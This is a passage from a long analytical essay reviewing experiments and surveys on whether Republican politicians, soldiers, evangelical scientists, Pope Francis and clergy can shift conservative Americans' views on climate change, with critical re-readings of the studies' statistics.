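Turnbull suffered a similar setback in Australia. As opposition leader in 2009, he negotiated with the Labor government over emissions trading, and his colleagues replaced him with Abbott by a single vote. But he became prime minister six years later. Kousser and Tranter also point to Arnold Schwarzenegger, the Republican governor of California, whose support for a major climate law helped him win reelection. Breaking with the party is probably safer in a state where Democrats and independents can make up for lost Republican votes.

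Republicans in competitive districts have a different problem. In 2018, Benegal and Scruggs named Representative Carlos Curbelo of Florida as someone who might be especially persuasive. He lost his seat to a Democrat that November. Two years later Carlos Gimenez won it back for the Republicans. As mayor of Miami-Dade County, Gimenez had stressed climate issues, but in Congress he has played them down, according to Brugger and Davidson (2025), in *Where are the climate Republicans?*

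### The Conservative Climate Caucus

Some Republicans have tried to reduce the risk by organizing. Representative John Curtis of Utah founded the House Conservative Climate Caucus in 2021 for members who want lower emissions without mandates or subsidies. It reported 85 members when Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa took over as chair in 2024. Membership had fallen to 81 by January 2025 (Axios, 2025) and to 66 by May 2026 (Davidson and Cama, 2026, *House conservative climate group leans into permitting*).

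Even at its largest, the caucus did not make the kind of statement that researchers test. It says that decades of global industrialization have contributed to climate change, which contradicts Inhofe. But Cama (2024) reports in *Vulnerable House Republicans flock to climate caucus* that it also regards fossil fuels as a "major part" of reducing emissions. The Hill's *Iowa Republican Miller-Meeks named new chair of Conservative Climate Caucus* reports that Miller-Meeks had a lifetime score of 12% from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group.

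Twelve of the caucus's 82 members in May 2024 came from districts that had voted for Joe Biden, and Democrats accused the caucus of giving vulnerable Republicans political cover. Voters who share that suspicion will learn little from what its members say about the climate.

In 2025, caucus leaders tried to save clean energy tax credits that Congress had passed under Biden. Twenty-one House Republicans signed letters urging leniency, but the party then voted almost unanimously to phase out the credits for wind and solar power. Representative Andrew Garbarino of New York argues that the credits would have ended immediately without the group's work. Curtis, by then a senator, and Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska helped win a slower phase-out. These efforts affected policy, but much of the work happened in private, where it could not influence public opinion.

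Davidson and Cama write that the caucus has been "mostly silent" since Republicans took control of Congress and the White House in 2025. It added no members in the year before their report and has turned to permitting reform, which would speed up government approval of energy projects. An affiliated fundraising committee had raised $54,000 since 2024, while Miller-Meeks raised $1.1 million for her own campaign in the first three months of 2026.

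Trump's hostility explains some of the silence. "No one has successfully gotten in Trump's bull's-eye and withstood it," Heather Reams, who leads a group that works with Republicans on clean energy, told Brugger and Davidson. Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming, now the second-ranking Senate Republican, once said all Republican lawmakers believed that climate change was real and that people contributed to it. When asked about emissions in 2025, he praised his party for pursuing "energy dominant" policies instead.

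Curbelo thinks that support for clean energy among Republicans in Congress has grown out of public view. He cites a Senate amendment to eliminate the wind and solar credits, which failed 79 to 21. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina also says that most of his colleagues have not changed their minds. They may be right, but few voters will conclude from a failed amendment that Republicans accept climate science.

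Membership figures don't show how often voters hear Republicans call for climate action, but a shrinking and mostly silent caucus is unlikely to reach many of them. In Zaller's model, people have to receive a message before they can accept it. Suppose 60% of Republicans hear Democrats call for climate action and 2% of those accept the message, while 3% hear a Republican do so and 20% of those accept it (invented numbers):

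Democratic speakers: 0.60 × 0.02 = 1.2% persuaded

Republican speakers: 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.6% persuaded

The Republican speakers are ten times as persuasive as the Democrats to those who hear them, but they change half as many minds because they reach far fewer people. To match the Democrats, they would have to reach 6% of Republicans, which a campaign might achieve by paying for advertising.

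## Soldiers and generals as climate messengers

Soldiers can warn about climate change without risking defeat in a Republican primary, as Bob Inglis did. Conservatives trust soldiers. Many people also assume that soldiers lean conservative, so a warning from one may be as surprising as one from a Republican senator. Soldiers also see flooding, one consequence of climate change, first-hand. *A call to arms for climate change* (Motta, Ralston and Spindel, 2021) cites an estimate that the naval base at Norfolk, Virginia, will flood 280 times a year by 2050, up from about ten times a year as of 2017.

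Many soldiers share the concern. When the same researchers surveyed service members in January 2019, nearly two-thirds expected climate change to cause military conflict over food and water, and more than three-quarters expected it to damage American bases.

### The security argument on its own

Researchers tested the national security argument before they tested military speakers. In *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019) took up a suggestion from an experiment Myers and colleagues published in 2012. In December 2010, Myers's team gave a national sample of 1,127 people an article of about 600 words on the risks climate change poses to the environment, public health or national security. Participants clicked on every sentence that made them hopeful or angry.

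The security article produced the most anger and the health article the least. The difference was largest among people who dismissed climate change, but it also appeared among people who doubted it. Both groups lean conservative, so the argument meant to persuade conservatives had angered the most skeptical of them. Myers and her co-authors speculated that doubters resented the use of a value they cared about to promote an issue they rejected, or that they didn't believe the claim. They also suggested that the effect might depend on whether the speaker suited the argument.

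The security article already cited military authority, but this didn't help. One of the two sentences that most angered the doubters reported the Pentagon's conclusion that global warming was likely to harm national security. A soldier or general who speaks in person might still be more persuasive than an unnamed journalist or an official document, especially one published under President Obama. The experiment also counted angry clicks, not changes of opinion, and only about 110 doubters and dismissers read the article.

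### Generals, party leaders and scientists with the same message

Bolsen and his co-authors varied the speaker and the frame separately. In July 2018 they recruited 1,850 people through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to ten conditions. Half read that climate change threatens national security, because migration and disputes over land or water could lead to war. The other half read that it threatens the environment through coastal flooding, droughts and wildfires. Both messages called for more energy efficiency and renewable energy.

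Each message came from military leaders "including generals and homeland security officers", Republican leaders in Congress, Democratic leaders in Congress, climate scientists, or, as the baseline, "some groups". The table shows how answers changed when the message came from military leaders instead of "some groups". The first belief is measured on a scale from 1 to 5, and the others on scales from 1 to 7.

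| Belief | Message | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change threatens national security | Security | +0.23 | +0.28 | +0.47 |
| | Environment | +0.35 | +0.57 | +0.13 |
| Support for clean energy laws | Security | +0.09 | +0.15 | +0.13 |
| | Environment | +0.22 | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| Climate change is happening | Security | −0.13 | +0.09 | −0.27 |
| | Environment | +0.13 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
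| Human-caused climate change is a hoax | Security | −0.10 | +0.19 | −0.61 |
| | Environment | −0.11 | −0.04 | +0.54 |

Military leaders made people more likely to see climate change as a threat to national security, whether they used the security message (p = .04) or the environmental one (p = .01). These p-values are one-tailed, meaning they count only chance results in one direction, and the usual two-tailed test would double them to about .08 and .02. But the two effects average +0.29 with a standard error of about 0.1, which is unlikely to be chance.

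In the full sample, military leaders did not make people more convinced that climate change is happening or that it threatens the environment. They did not clearly raise support for clean energy laws either, although the increase of 0.22 with the environmental message had a one-tailed p-value of .09. Bolsen and his co-authors suggest that a source changes people's beliefs about subjects on which they consider it an expert. The speaker's expertise apparently had to match the belief rather than the topic of the message, since the generals' effect on the security question was at least as large when they talked about wildfires. Readers may simply have inferred that anything generals worry about is a security problem.

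If so, the military's influence has a built-in limit. Someone who learns from an admiral that rising seas endanger Norfolk has a good reason to want a sea wall there but less reason to want a carbon tax, because the admiral has no special knowledge of why the seas are rising or how to stop them.

### Republicans in the 2018 experiment

The environmental message from military leaders mainly affected Democrats, whose belief that climate change threatens security rose by 0.57, compared with 0.13 among Republicans. The security message raised that belief among Republicans by 0.47, from a baseline of 2.09. Republicans who read the security message from generals were also less likely to call climate change a hoax or to think that politics drives climate research.

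These results for Republicans come from about 55 people per group, and the two baseline groups, which read messages attributed to "some groups," differed from each other. In those groups, Republicans rated the security threat at 2.09 on average after the security message and 2.48 after the environmental message. When the messages came from military leaders, the averages were 2.56 and 2.61. The generals' apparent advantage with the security message therefore comes almost entirely from the low baseline of 2.09.

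An unattributed security message may have put Republicans off, as it did the doubters in 2010, and the generals may have reversed that effect. Or the first baseline group may have happened to include more skeptical people, since the difference of 0.39 has a standard error of about 0.24. The answers about a hoax have the same problem, as generals appeared to reduce this belief by 0.61 with one message and increase it by 0.54 with the other, making almost no difference across both.

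Republican leaders changed more of Republicans' views than military leaders did. When Republican leaders delivered the environmental message, Republicans rated the environmental threat 0.50 points higher on the five-point scale and agreed more that scientists have reached a consensus (+0.60 on the seven-point scale). Support for clean energy laws rose by 0.51, but with a standard error of 0.36. When the same leaders delivered the security message, Republicans' agreement that politics drives climate research fell by almost a point. As in Tesler's experiment, the cue described a group of leaders, which may be why it worked when Merkley and Stecula's supportive Republican cues did not.

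Surprisingly, when climate scientists delivered the security message, people were less convinced that climate change is happening (−0.41) and less supportive of clean energy laws (−0.31) than when "some groups" delivered it. Readers may object when scientists talk about war, which is outside their field. Scientists made hardly any difference in the full sample when they delivered the environmental message, which matched their expertise.

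That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Belief that climate change is happening fell by 0.17 among Democrats and 0.32 among Republicans, both less than the 0.41 drop in the whole sample. The larger overall drop must come from independents or from chance differences in how many people from each party ended up in each group. The researchers also state in their closing discussion that scientists reduced the perceived threat to national security, and Kodack repeats this in *New Study Highlights Military Leadership Impact on Climate Change Perceptions*, a summary for the Center for Climate and Security. In the reported results, the perceived threat to national security hardly changed (−0.04), while the perceived threat to the environment fell.

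The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. The researchers compared four sources with a baseline, for two messages and seven questions, which makes 56 comparisons in the full sample alone. They treated one-tailed p-values up to .10 as significant, whichever way the result pointed. Chance alone would produce about 11 such results:

56 × 0.20 ≈ 11

The researchers found 17 effects. Some are probably real, but we can't tell which ones from the count. The generals' effect on the security question is among the most credible, because the researchers predicted it for the security message and it also appeared with the other message.

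### An ordinary soldier instead of a general

Motta and his co-authors wondered whether a soldier without high rank could do as well, since people might suspect senior officers of political ambition. In May 2019 they showed each of 1,702 people one of five short articles. Four were invented opinion pieces about climate change. Each named as its author either a climate scientist writing in *Scientific American* or a soldier with ten years in the Army writing in *The Military Times*, and stressed either the environment or national security. The fifth, a control, was about the history of baseball.

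The researchers reported the largest effects among the strongest conservatives. Their statistical model predicts that 16% of those who read about baseball would say humans are causing climate change, and 19% would call its effects very or extremely dangerous. For those who read a soldier's message about national security, the figures are 38% and 31%. The 22-point increase in belief is large for a single article, while the increase in perceived danger is statistically weaker. Support for four climate policies, including limits on power plant emissions, did not change.

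The baseball comparison can't show whether the soldier made the difference, because the soldier's readers also read a security argument, and for that matter an article about climate change. But the other three articles allow a better comparison. The researchers' model adds up published coefficients to get the log-odds of an answer, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts these to a probability. For the strongest conservatives who read about national security, the calculations for human causation are:

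soldier: 2.66 − 4.31 − 0.47 + 1.63 = −0.49, or 38%

scientist: 2.66 − 4.31 − 0.06 + 1.19 = −0.52, or 37%

The same method gives the remaining figures.

| Article read by the strongest conservatives | Humans are causing climate change | Its effects are very or extremely dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 16% | 19% |
| Scientist on the environment | 32% | 23% |
| Soldier on the environment | 31% | 19% |
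| Scientist on national security | 37% | 27% |
| Soldier on national security | 38% | 31% |

A scientist who made the security argument did about as well as the soldier. On human causation, most of the 22-point increase came from reading any article about climate change, and the security argument added about 5 to 7 points. Replacing the scientist with a soldier raised or lowered the figure by a point. On danger, the soldier did 4 points better than the scientist with the security argument and 4 points worse with the environmental one. This would fit the idea that speakers should match their arguments, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance, because each group had about 340 people and only some of them were strong conservatives.

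The design can separate the effect of the speaker from that of the frame, and there is little sign that the soldier mattered. Motta and his co-authors present the combination of soldier and security as a successful strategy, which may be true in a limited sense, since the most effective article had both. But a campaign with only a scientist available would have lost very little by using one. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 experiment, in which scientists seemed to do harm when they talked about security.

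The model also predicts slightly less concern on the left after the soldier's security article. The share of the strongest liberals who considered climate change very or extremely dangerous was 85% after that article, compared with 91% after the baseball article. That drop is not statistically significant, but it contributed to the narrower gap between liberals and conservatives that the researchers were testing for.

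Motta and his co-authors suggest that their articles did not change support for policies because the articles did not recommend any. But the 2018 messages recommended clean energy, and military leaders still did not clearly increase support for it. In *New Research Shows Importance of Military Personnel Communicating the Risks*, Kodack claims that enlisted personnel can persuade skeptics even better than senior leaders can. Neither experiment could have shown this, because the 2019 experiment included no senior leaders and the 2018 one included no ordinary soldiers.

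### The Pentagon since January 2025

Both experiments took place during Donald Trump's first term, when he dismissed climate change but the Pentagon did not. James Mattis, for a time his defense secretary, called climate change a challenge that required a response from the whole government, according to Scientific American. In its *Climate Adaptation Plan 2024–2027*, published in September 2024, the Department of Defense attributed tens of billions of dollars in costs over the previous decade to extreme weather. A campaign could truthfully tell conservatives that the country's military leaders were worried.

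Advocates can't truthfully say that the U.S. military's current leaders treat climate change as a security concern. WFAE's *Among the Trump administration's first Pentagon cuts* (2025) reports that Trump rescinded a 2021 order in which President Joe Biden had called climate change a national security concern. Pete Hegseth, Trump's defense secretary, said his department was "not in the business of climate change". In March 2025 the military canceled more than 90 studies, including some that Hegseth had dismissed as climate change "crap", according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon axes 91 climate studies Hegseth spurns as ‘crap’* (2025). Waldman (2025), in *Hegseth*, describes a memo from the same month that ordered a review of climate references in mission statements and planning documents.

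In September 2025 Hegseth summoned almost 800 generals, admirals and senior enlisted leaders to a base in Virginia and promised them "no more climate change worship". He also called on officers who did not fully share his approach to resign (Breaking Defense, 2025). Bowman (2025) reports that he later ordered troops to watch or read the speech. A serving general who warned the public about climate change would be defying the defense secretary.

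The Pentagon still prepares for floods and storms. Hegseth's March 2025 memo exempted work on extreme weather, and in October 2026 he announced a program called FORTRESS America. WTKR's *FORTRESS America* (2026) lists the program's five parts, which include energy independence and stronger bases. None mentions climate change, so people who learn from this program that bases are in danger will hear nothing about emissions.

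Retired service members are free to speak. In *Pentagon retreats from climate fight even as heat and storms slam troops* (Alexander, 2025), Vida Rivera, a former Marine gunnery sergeant, describes how she collapsed from heat exhaustion early in her career. The annual rate of heat exhaustion among service members rose by 52% between 2020 and 2024. Rivera's advantage is that she can describe the harm from experience, without interpreting climate science or predicting a war.

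But a Republican who has followed the dispute over the Pentagon's climate studies may dismiss a soldier who worries about the climate as a Democrat, or may be more impressed because the soldier has more to lose. Democratic members of Congress protested when the Pentagon cancelled the studies, according to Reuters' *Democratic lawmakers slam Pentagon for scrapping climate studies*, and Scientific American reports that a Pentagon spokesman called "climate zealotry" one of the "woke chimeras of the Left". Neither experiment tested how such a dispute changes a soldier's influence. Participants read one message and no reply to it, whereas in 2026 the defense secretary would reply.

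### Who trusts the military now

Republican confidence in the military has grown since the papers on these experiments discussed it, at least compared with its level under Biden. In 2024, according to Gallup, confidence was essentially the same in both parties. A year later, with Trump back in office, it had risen by 18 points among Republicans and fallen by 21 among Democrats (Gallup, *Democrats' Confidence in U.S. Institutions Sinks to New Low*). Deseret News (2025) puts the Republican figure at 88%. By June 2026 the parties were 46 points apart (Gallup, *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*). The national figure barely changed, from 62% in 2025 to 61% in 2026.

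Republicans' extra trust in the military may not help a soldier persuade them on climate change. The armed forces can't have changed that much in a year, but their civilian leaders did, and Gallup suggests that confidence in institutions may depend less on how they perform than on who has power over them. If Republicans' extra trust is trust in Trump's and Hegseth's leadership, a soldier who contradicts both men can't count on it. The fall in trust among Democrats could matter too, since military leaders' largest effect in the 2018 experiment was on Democrats' view of the security threat.

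The gap between Republicans' and Democrats' confidence in veterans is 23 points, half the gap for the military as an institution. *Majorities Across Parties Trust Veterans as Elected Leaders* (Maese, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which 84% of Republicans, 69% of independents and 61% of Democrats had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in veterans. Only 57% of adults under 35 had that much confidence, compared with 79% of those aged 55 and older, so a veteran may suit an older audience better. Retired officers are also outside Hegseth's chain of command. They include Ronald Keys, an Air Force general whose climate videos researchers later tested as online advertisements.

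## Evangelical speakers, clergy and the Pope

Religious leaders reach about 47% of Americans, according to a presentation in Catholic Climate Covenant's June 2026 webinar, *Climate Communications to Empower Action and Solutions*. Their listeners include white evangelical Protestants, whom Veldman and co-authors describe in a review as the country's most skeptical major religious group on climate change.

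A religious speaker might persuade people because listeners trust someone of their own faith, or because believers defer to the speaker's moral authority. The speaker might also reveal that other believers already accept climate change, which changes what people think is normal in their church. A campaign would need to know which of these works, because almost any sincere believer can appeal to a shared faith, but only a few people have the authority of a bishop or a pope, and a poll might be enough to show what other believers think.

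### A climate scientist at evangelical colleges

Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist at Texas Tech University and an evangelical Christian, lectured on climate change at an evangelical college and later appeared in video ads aimed at conservatives. *Assessing the Influence of an Educational Presentation on Climate Change Beliefs* (Webb and Hayhoe, 2017) surveyed 88 students at the college before and after they heard the lecture. One group heard her live, another watched a recording, and a third watched the recording without the material on common misconceptions.

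The college was Houghton, in New York State. About half of the students were conservatives and Republicans, 28% were liberals and Democrats, and 63% were evangelicals, according to *Study* (dana1981, 2017), a post on the website Skeptical Science. The lectures lasted 33 to 53 minutes. Hayhoe spent about six of them on ethics drawn from theology and also explained how faith differs from science. The table shows how many students gave a more accepting or more worried answer afterward.

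| Question | Students whose answer rose |
|---|---|
| How much harm warming will do | 67% |
| How high a priority it should be | 55% |
| How worried they are | 52% |
| Whether warming is happening | 48% |
| Whether humans are causing it | 39% |
| Whether scientists agree | 27% |

Most of the other students didn't change their answers. The figures seem to include any upward step, even one from fairly sure to very sure, so we can't tell from them how many skeptics changed their minds.

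The three versions of the lecture worked about equally well, but the groups averaged only 29 students. A difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a 20-point difference.

In *Changing Evangelical Minds on Climate Change* (2019), Doug Hayhoe, Mark Bloom and Brian Webb showed a recording of the lecture at Houghton, Dallas Baptist University in Texas and Tyndale University College in Canada. Answers changed significantly on almost every question. The most conservative students, at Dallas Baptist, changed at least as much as the others. There, the share who thought global warming was happening rose from 51% to 87%, according to Physics World's *Evangelical source changes evangelical minds on climate* (2019). If nobody moved the other way, about three-quarters of the students who had not accepted warming now did:

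(87 − 51) / (100 − 51) ≈ 73%

That is a larger change than any of the experiments with politicians or soldiers produced. A serious limitation is that every student in both studies watched some version of the lecture, so there was no comparison group that watched something else. People who answer the same questions before and after a lecture can guess which answers are supposed to change, and students may feel some pressure to show that they learned what their college wanted to teach.

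The Dallas Baptist students answered the questions again a month later, when that pressure should have weakened, and most of the gains were still significant. Few messenger experiments test people again after a month. The size and persistence of the gains make it likely that the lecture changed many students' views, at least for a while. But college students may be easier to persuade than their parents. An independent team should repeat the work, because Doug Hayhoe, a coauthor of both papers, is the speaker's father.

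It is much less clear that shared faith contributed to the change. Some students in the 2019 study watched a shorter lecture without the Christian material, and their views changed as much as the other students' on every question except one about Christian responsibility. The researchers suggest that the setting, an evangelical college with a sponsor on its faculty, may matter more than religious content. Doug Hayhoe adds that a climate scientist not known to be evangelical might do just as well if a church or Christian college hosted the lecture.

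Both suggestions are reasonable, but the study tested neither. All three colleges were evangelical, and the same evangelical scientist gave every version of the lecture. Perhaps any clear half-hour explanation would have worked. In Motta's experiment with soldiers, similarly, most of the effect came from reading any article about climate change. A better test would be to show one recorded lecture at both evangelical and secular colleges, and introduce the speaker as an evangelical to only half of the students at each.

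*A Social Identity Approach to Engaging Christians* (Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues, 2019) studied Christian identity with larger samples, using two national surveys of 2,544 people in total and two experiments with 1,620. In the surveys, Christian Americans named "protecting God's creation" as a top reason for wanting to reduce global warming. This is useful to a pastor whose congregation already wants to act, but it doesn't show which argument would persuade a skeptic, because people who give a reason for wanting to reduce warming have already accepted that it is a problem.

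### Did Pope Francis change Catholics' minds?

Pope Francis had a far larger audience than Hayhoe and more authority among Catholics than any visiting lecturer could have. In June 2015 he released the encyclical *Laudato si'*, a formal letter of church teaching. It cited the scientific consensus on climate change and called preventing its damage a moral imperative.

American Catholics were as divided by party on climate change as everyone else. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) cites Pew figures showing that, before the release, 62% of Catholic Democrats and 24% of Catholic Republicans believed in human-caused climate change. After the release, conservative Catholics had a pope who disagreed with most of their party's leaders.

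Edward Maibach and colleagues thought the Pope had made Americans more concerned about global warming. Their 2015 report, *The Francis Effect*, compared surveys from that spring and autumn and found that concern had grown, especially among Catholics. Some Americans said the Pope had influenced their views. *The perceived potential of religion in mitigating climate change*, a study of religious groups in Germany and Switzerland, lists this work among the evidence that religion can help mitigate climate change.

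People are poor judges of what changed their minds, as Cohen's students were. Other events in those six months could also have raised concern. Concern could have fallen among conservative Catholics even if the average for all Catholics rose.

Li and colleagues looked at conservatives and liberals separately. They used 1,381 telephone interviews from the week before the encyclical's release and 1,374 from the two weeks after it, with extra Catholics in both surveys. In the second survey, 29% of respondents had heard of the encyclical. They combined the surveys and compared people who had heard of the encyclical, or of the plan to issue it, with people who had not.

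Knowing about the encyclical was associated with more concern about climate change among liberals and less among conservatives, but not with more concern in the public as a whole. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change*, Li said the Pope's call had "backfired" with conservatives, both Catholic and non-Catholic.

The word is too strong for this evidence. Nobody assigned people to hear about the encyclical, and those who heard about it probably followed the news more closely. Tesler found that conservatives who follow the news are more skeptical about climate change anyway. The example below shows what could happen if the encyclical had no effect on anyone.

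| Conservatives (invented numbers) | People | Concerned about climate change | Heard of the encyclical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow political news | 100 | 30% | 60% |
| Ignore political news | 100 | 50% | 20% |

Of the 80 people who had heard of it, 28 (35%) are concerned, compared with 52 (43%) of the 120 who had not. Conservatives who knew about the encyclical would be 8 points less concerned than those who didn't, even though it changed nobody's mind. Li and colleagues adjusted their estimates for education and for use of conservative and liberal news outlets in the previous week. That should reduce the problem, but people who use the same outlets can differ a lot in how much attention they pay.

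### A lower opinion of the Pope

Catholics considered the Pope more credible on climate change than non-Catholics did. But conservative Catholics who had heard about the encyclical rated him less credible than those who hadn't.

Prominent Catholic Republicans had offered Catholics a way to disagree with the Pope on climate change. Jeb Bush, then running for president, said that he didn't get his economic policy from the Pope, and former senator Rick Santorum said the church should leave science to scientists. On this view, a Catholic can revere the Pope but ignore him on climate change, because the subject is outside his expertise. Bolsen and his co-authors made a similar suggestion about generals.

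This defense applies less well to the survey question, which asked how credible the Pope was when he spoke about "moral obligations to address climate change", because moral obligations are a pope's subject. Conservative Catholics who gave him a low rating either doubted him on a moral question or reacted to the words "climate change" and paid little attention to the rest of the question.

In a second study, Asheley Landrum and colleagues used repeated interviews with the same people. They concluded that people accepted or rejected the encyclical's messages depending on how credible they found Francis, and that conservative ideology lowered his credibility while liberal ideology raised it (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2017).

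The two studies differ on cause and effect. Landrum and colleagues argue that conservatives reject the message because they don't trust the messenger, while Li and colleagues propose that conservative Catholics trusted the messenger less because they disliked the message. If the first explanation is right, a pope whom conservatives liked better might have persuaded them, but if the second is right, he would have lost their trust as soon as he brought up climate change. Surveys can't easily separate the two explanations, but a campaign that plans to rely on a popular speaker's reputation ought to worry that speaking about climate change will damage it.

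One study of the encyclical was more encouraging. In *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States*, Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020) also used panel data from before and after the release. They concluded that the Pope influenced Catholics both by changing their beliefs about the facts and by making them see a moral question. In a 2017 experiment by Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues, people who briefly saw a photograph of Francis were more inclined to regard climate change as a moral issue. However, people can believe that it would be immoral to damage the climate and still doubt that anyone is doing so.

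Religious authority can also reduce concern. *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern* reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 3,300 adults to read one of two invented articles or none. One article claimed that religious scholars agreed that God, not human beings, controls the Earth's future, and the other claimed the reverse. People who read that God was in control were less likely to call climate change a major problem, to want new policies or to request information about it. Similar beliefs are common among evangelicals. In a 2014 survey cited by Li and colleagues, 77% of evangelical Protestants attributed natural disasters to the biblical end times and 49% to climate change. A pastor who wants to raise concern may therefore have to address the congregation's beliefs about God's plans as well as its beliefs about climate science.

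Most Catholics never heard the Pope's message in church. In a survey from July 2015, also cited by Li and colleagues, 40% of American Catholics knew of the encyclical, and 23% of those had heard about it at Mass:

0.40 × 0.23 ≈ 9%

The rest got the news elsewhere, in some cases from hosts like Rush Limbaugh, who described the Pope's criticism of capitalism as Marxist. The surveys therefore measured the effect of the papal letter as journalists and commentators presented it. They are weak evidence of what would have happened if every priest had preached on it.

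### Clergy who agree but keep quiet

Many religious leaders, not only priests, avoid discussing climate change. *Most Christian American religious leaders silently believe in climate change* (Syropoulos and Sparkman, 2025) analyzed a national sample of 1,600 religious leaders, most of them Christian. Nearly 90% believed that humans contribute to climate change, but about half had never discussed it with their congregation, and only a quarter had mentioned it more than once or twice.

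The researchers then asked 987 Christians to estimate how many leaders believe in human-caused climate change. Syropoulos presented the results by denomination at the Catholic Climate Covenant webinar.

| Denomination | Leaders who believe | Churchgoers' estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal and moderate Christians | 96% | 51% | 45 |
| Roman Catholics | 94% | 52% | 42 |
| Black Protestants | 89% | 50% | 39 |
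| Evangelicals and fundamentalists | 82% | 40% | 42 |

Most pastors who believe in human-caused climate change say little or nothing about it. Churchgoers may take this silence as a sign of doubt, just as listeners might take the silence of Republican senators.

However, the size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as belief. Of the leaders surveyed, 60% thought humans play a major role in climate change and another 30% thought humans play a minor one. Churchgoers might well consider the second group skeptics. If churchgoers were estimating how many leaders think humans are mainly responsible, the right answer was closer to 60%, and their average guess of 48% was only about 12 points too low.

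The survey may also be out of date. The two researchers say in The Conversation's *Research shows that a majority of Christian religious leaders accept the reality* that the data come from 2023 and 2024. But *Climate change beliefs among Christian religious leaders and their congregations* (2025), from ICPSR, the archive that distributes the survey, dates it to 2019 and 2020. If the archive is right, churchgoers were estimating the beliefs of leaders who had answered several years earlier. This would explain the gap only if many clergy had since changed their minds.

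### What happened when churchgoers were told

In the last part of the study, which used a new sample of 959 Christians, Syropoulos and Sparkman told about half the participants how many leaders accept human-caused climate change, both nationally and in their own denomination. Those who were told estimated that about 80% of leaders accept it, compared with about 50% among those who weren't. They also gave a higher estimate for ordinary members of churches like their own, 70% compared with 53%.

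Informed churchgoers were also more likely to think that climate action fits their church's values, and that voting for a politician who opposes it does not. The experiment shows that the information changed these beliefs, but they are all about a church. An evangelical who learns that most pastors accept climate change can revise his view of pastors without revising his view of the climate. The effects that the researchers emphasize don't include changes in anyone's own belief or concern. Their article in The Conversation says that churchgoers who learn about the consensus "report taking steps to reduce its effects", but the results it then describes are about values and voting, not steps that anyone took.

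People's guesses may have become less accurate when they rose from 53% to 70%, because the message gave no information about ordinary members and people inferred their views from those of the leaders. In national polls from March 2026, between 48% and 64% of adults attributed warming mainly to human activity, depending on the question. Unless churchgoers had a much looser definition in mind, the guess of 53% was probably closer to the truth. A campaign that relies on this inference could suffer when people talk to their neighbors after the service and hear what they think.

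The information did make people in some liberal and moderate congregations more comfortable talking about climate change with fellow churchgoers, according to ASU News' *Majority of American religious leaders silently believe in climate change* (2025). Those churches have the fewest skeptics to persuade. Similar messages about the general public have had weak effects too. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* tested such a message in several countries, telling people who already believed in climate change how many of their fellow citizens agreed. They became only slightly more willing to express their opinion, by 0.05 standard deviations, and no more willing to change how they live.

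Hearing a pastor talk about climate change might influence churchgoers more than reading a statistic. According to Syropoulos's slides, churchgoers whose leader talks about climate change are 2.3 times as likely to discuss it with other members and 2.5 times as likely to attend a climate event at church. But the leader's talk may not be the cause, since people choose their churches and a pastor with an interested congregation has more reason to raise the subject. Syropoulos and Sparkman did not test what happens when pastors speak, and they describe such a test as a natural next step.

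### When faith and party disagree

Syropoulos told Walker (2026), in *The climate conversation many US pastors avoid*, that some pastors stay silent on climate change because they feel poorly prepared, and others because they don't consider such a political issue their role. Fear of a conservative congregation explains less of the silence than the researchers expected. Leaders who shared their congregation's politics kept quiet roughly as often as those who didn't, Sparkman says in Boston College's *Climate silence*.

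Clergy who do speak can face a backlash, as Bob Inglis did. Ken Taylor, who preaches at a Lutheran church in Maryland, told Walker that "a very loud minority" asks why he brings politics into the pulpit, and that some members have left because of it. If the most skeptical members leave, the pastor ends up with a congregation that agrees with him, even though he has persuaded nobody.

Taylor's critics mistook his religious message for a political one, and the survey evidence suggests that this is common. *An (Un)Holy Trinity* found that believers in God and nonbelievers differ in how much climate change distresses them, but that the difference disappears after controlling for political orientation. At least on that measure, religious Americans' skepticism has more to do with their politics than with their faith.

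Conservative students at Dallas Baptist changed their answers after hearing Hayhoe, but conservative Catholics apparently did not follow the Pope. One reason may be that the students listened to Hayhoe for at least half an hour without hearing a rebuttal, while conservative Catholics could hear politicians and broadcasters on their own side dispute the encyclical even before it was released. Solution aversion may also have played a part, since the Pope criticized unfettered capitalism and wanted to phase out fossil fuels, while Hayhoe mostly explained the evidence.

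The comparison is rough because the lecture studies had no control group and the surveys on the encyclical could not determine who heard about it. Still, the lectures are the best evidence that a religious speaker can move skeptics, and party leaders played no part in them. Party leaders did speak up about the encyclical, and many conservative Catholics seem to have sided with them and thought less of the Pope.

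A pastor is somewhere between the two. His congregation listens to him for part of Sunday morning, but to talk radio for much of the week. Bradley Mattson, an Episcopal priest in Pennsylvania, told Walker that he began by giving his congregation fresh vegetables, went on to pollinators and herb gardens, and only later took up land stewardship and watershed protection. Most of his members have gone along with it. This approach gives partisans little to object to, but people can garden for years without forming an opinion about what causes global warming.

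## Conservative messengers in a real advertising campaign

Unlike the messages in most of these experiments, an advertisement has to compete with everything else on a person's screen, and people can skip it. *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising*, a 2021 article in *Nature Climate Change* by Matthew Goldberg, Abel Gustafson, Seth Rosenthal and Anthony Leiserowitz, reports a test of climate messages under those conditions. For a month, General Keys and three other speakers addressed conservative voters in online video ads.

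### Four speakers in two districts

The videos came from New Climate Voices, a campaign that conservative leaders launched to reach other conservatives. Besides Keys, the speakers were Katharine Hayhoe, Bob Inglis and Jerry Taylor, a Republican who ran the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank. Keys says in one video that rising seas affect at least 19 military bases, according to The Journalist's Resource. Inglis talks about jobs and wealth, and Hayhoe presents clean energy as a way of "protecting our way of life" (National Observer).

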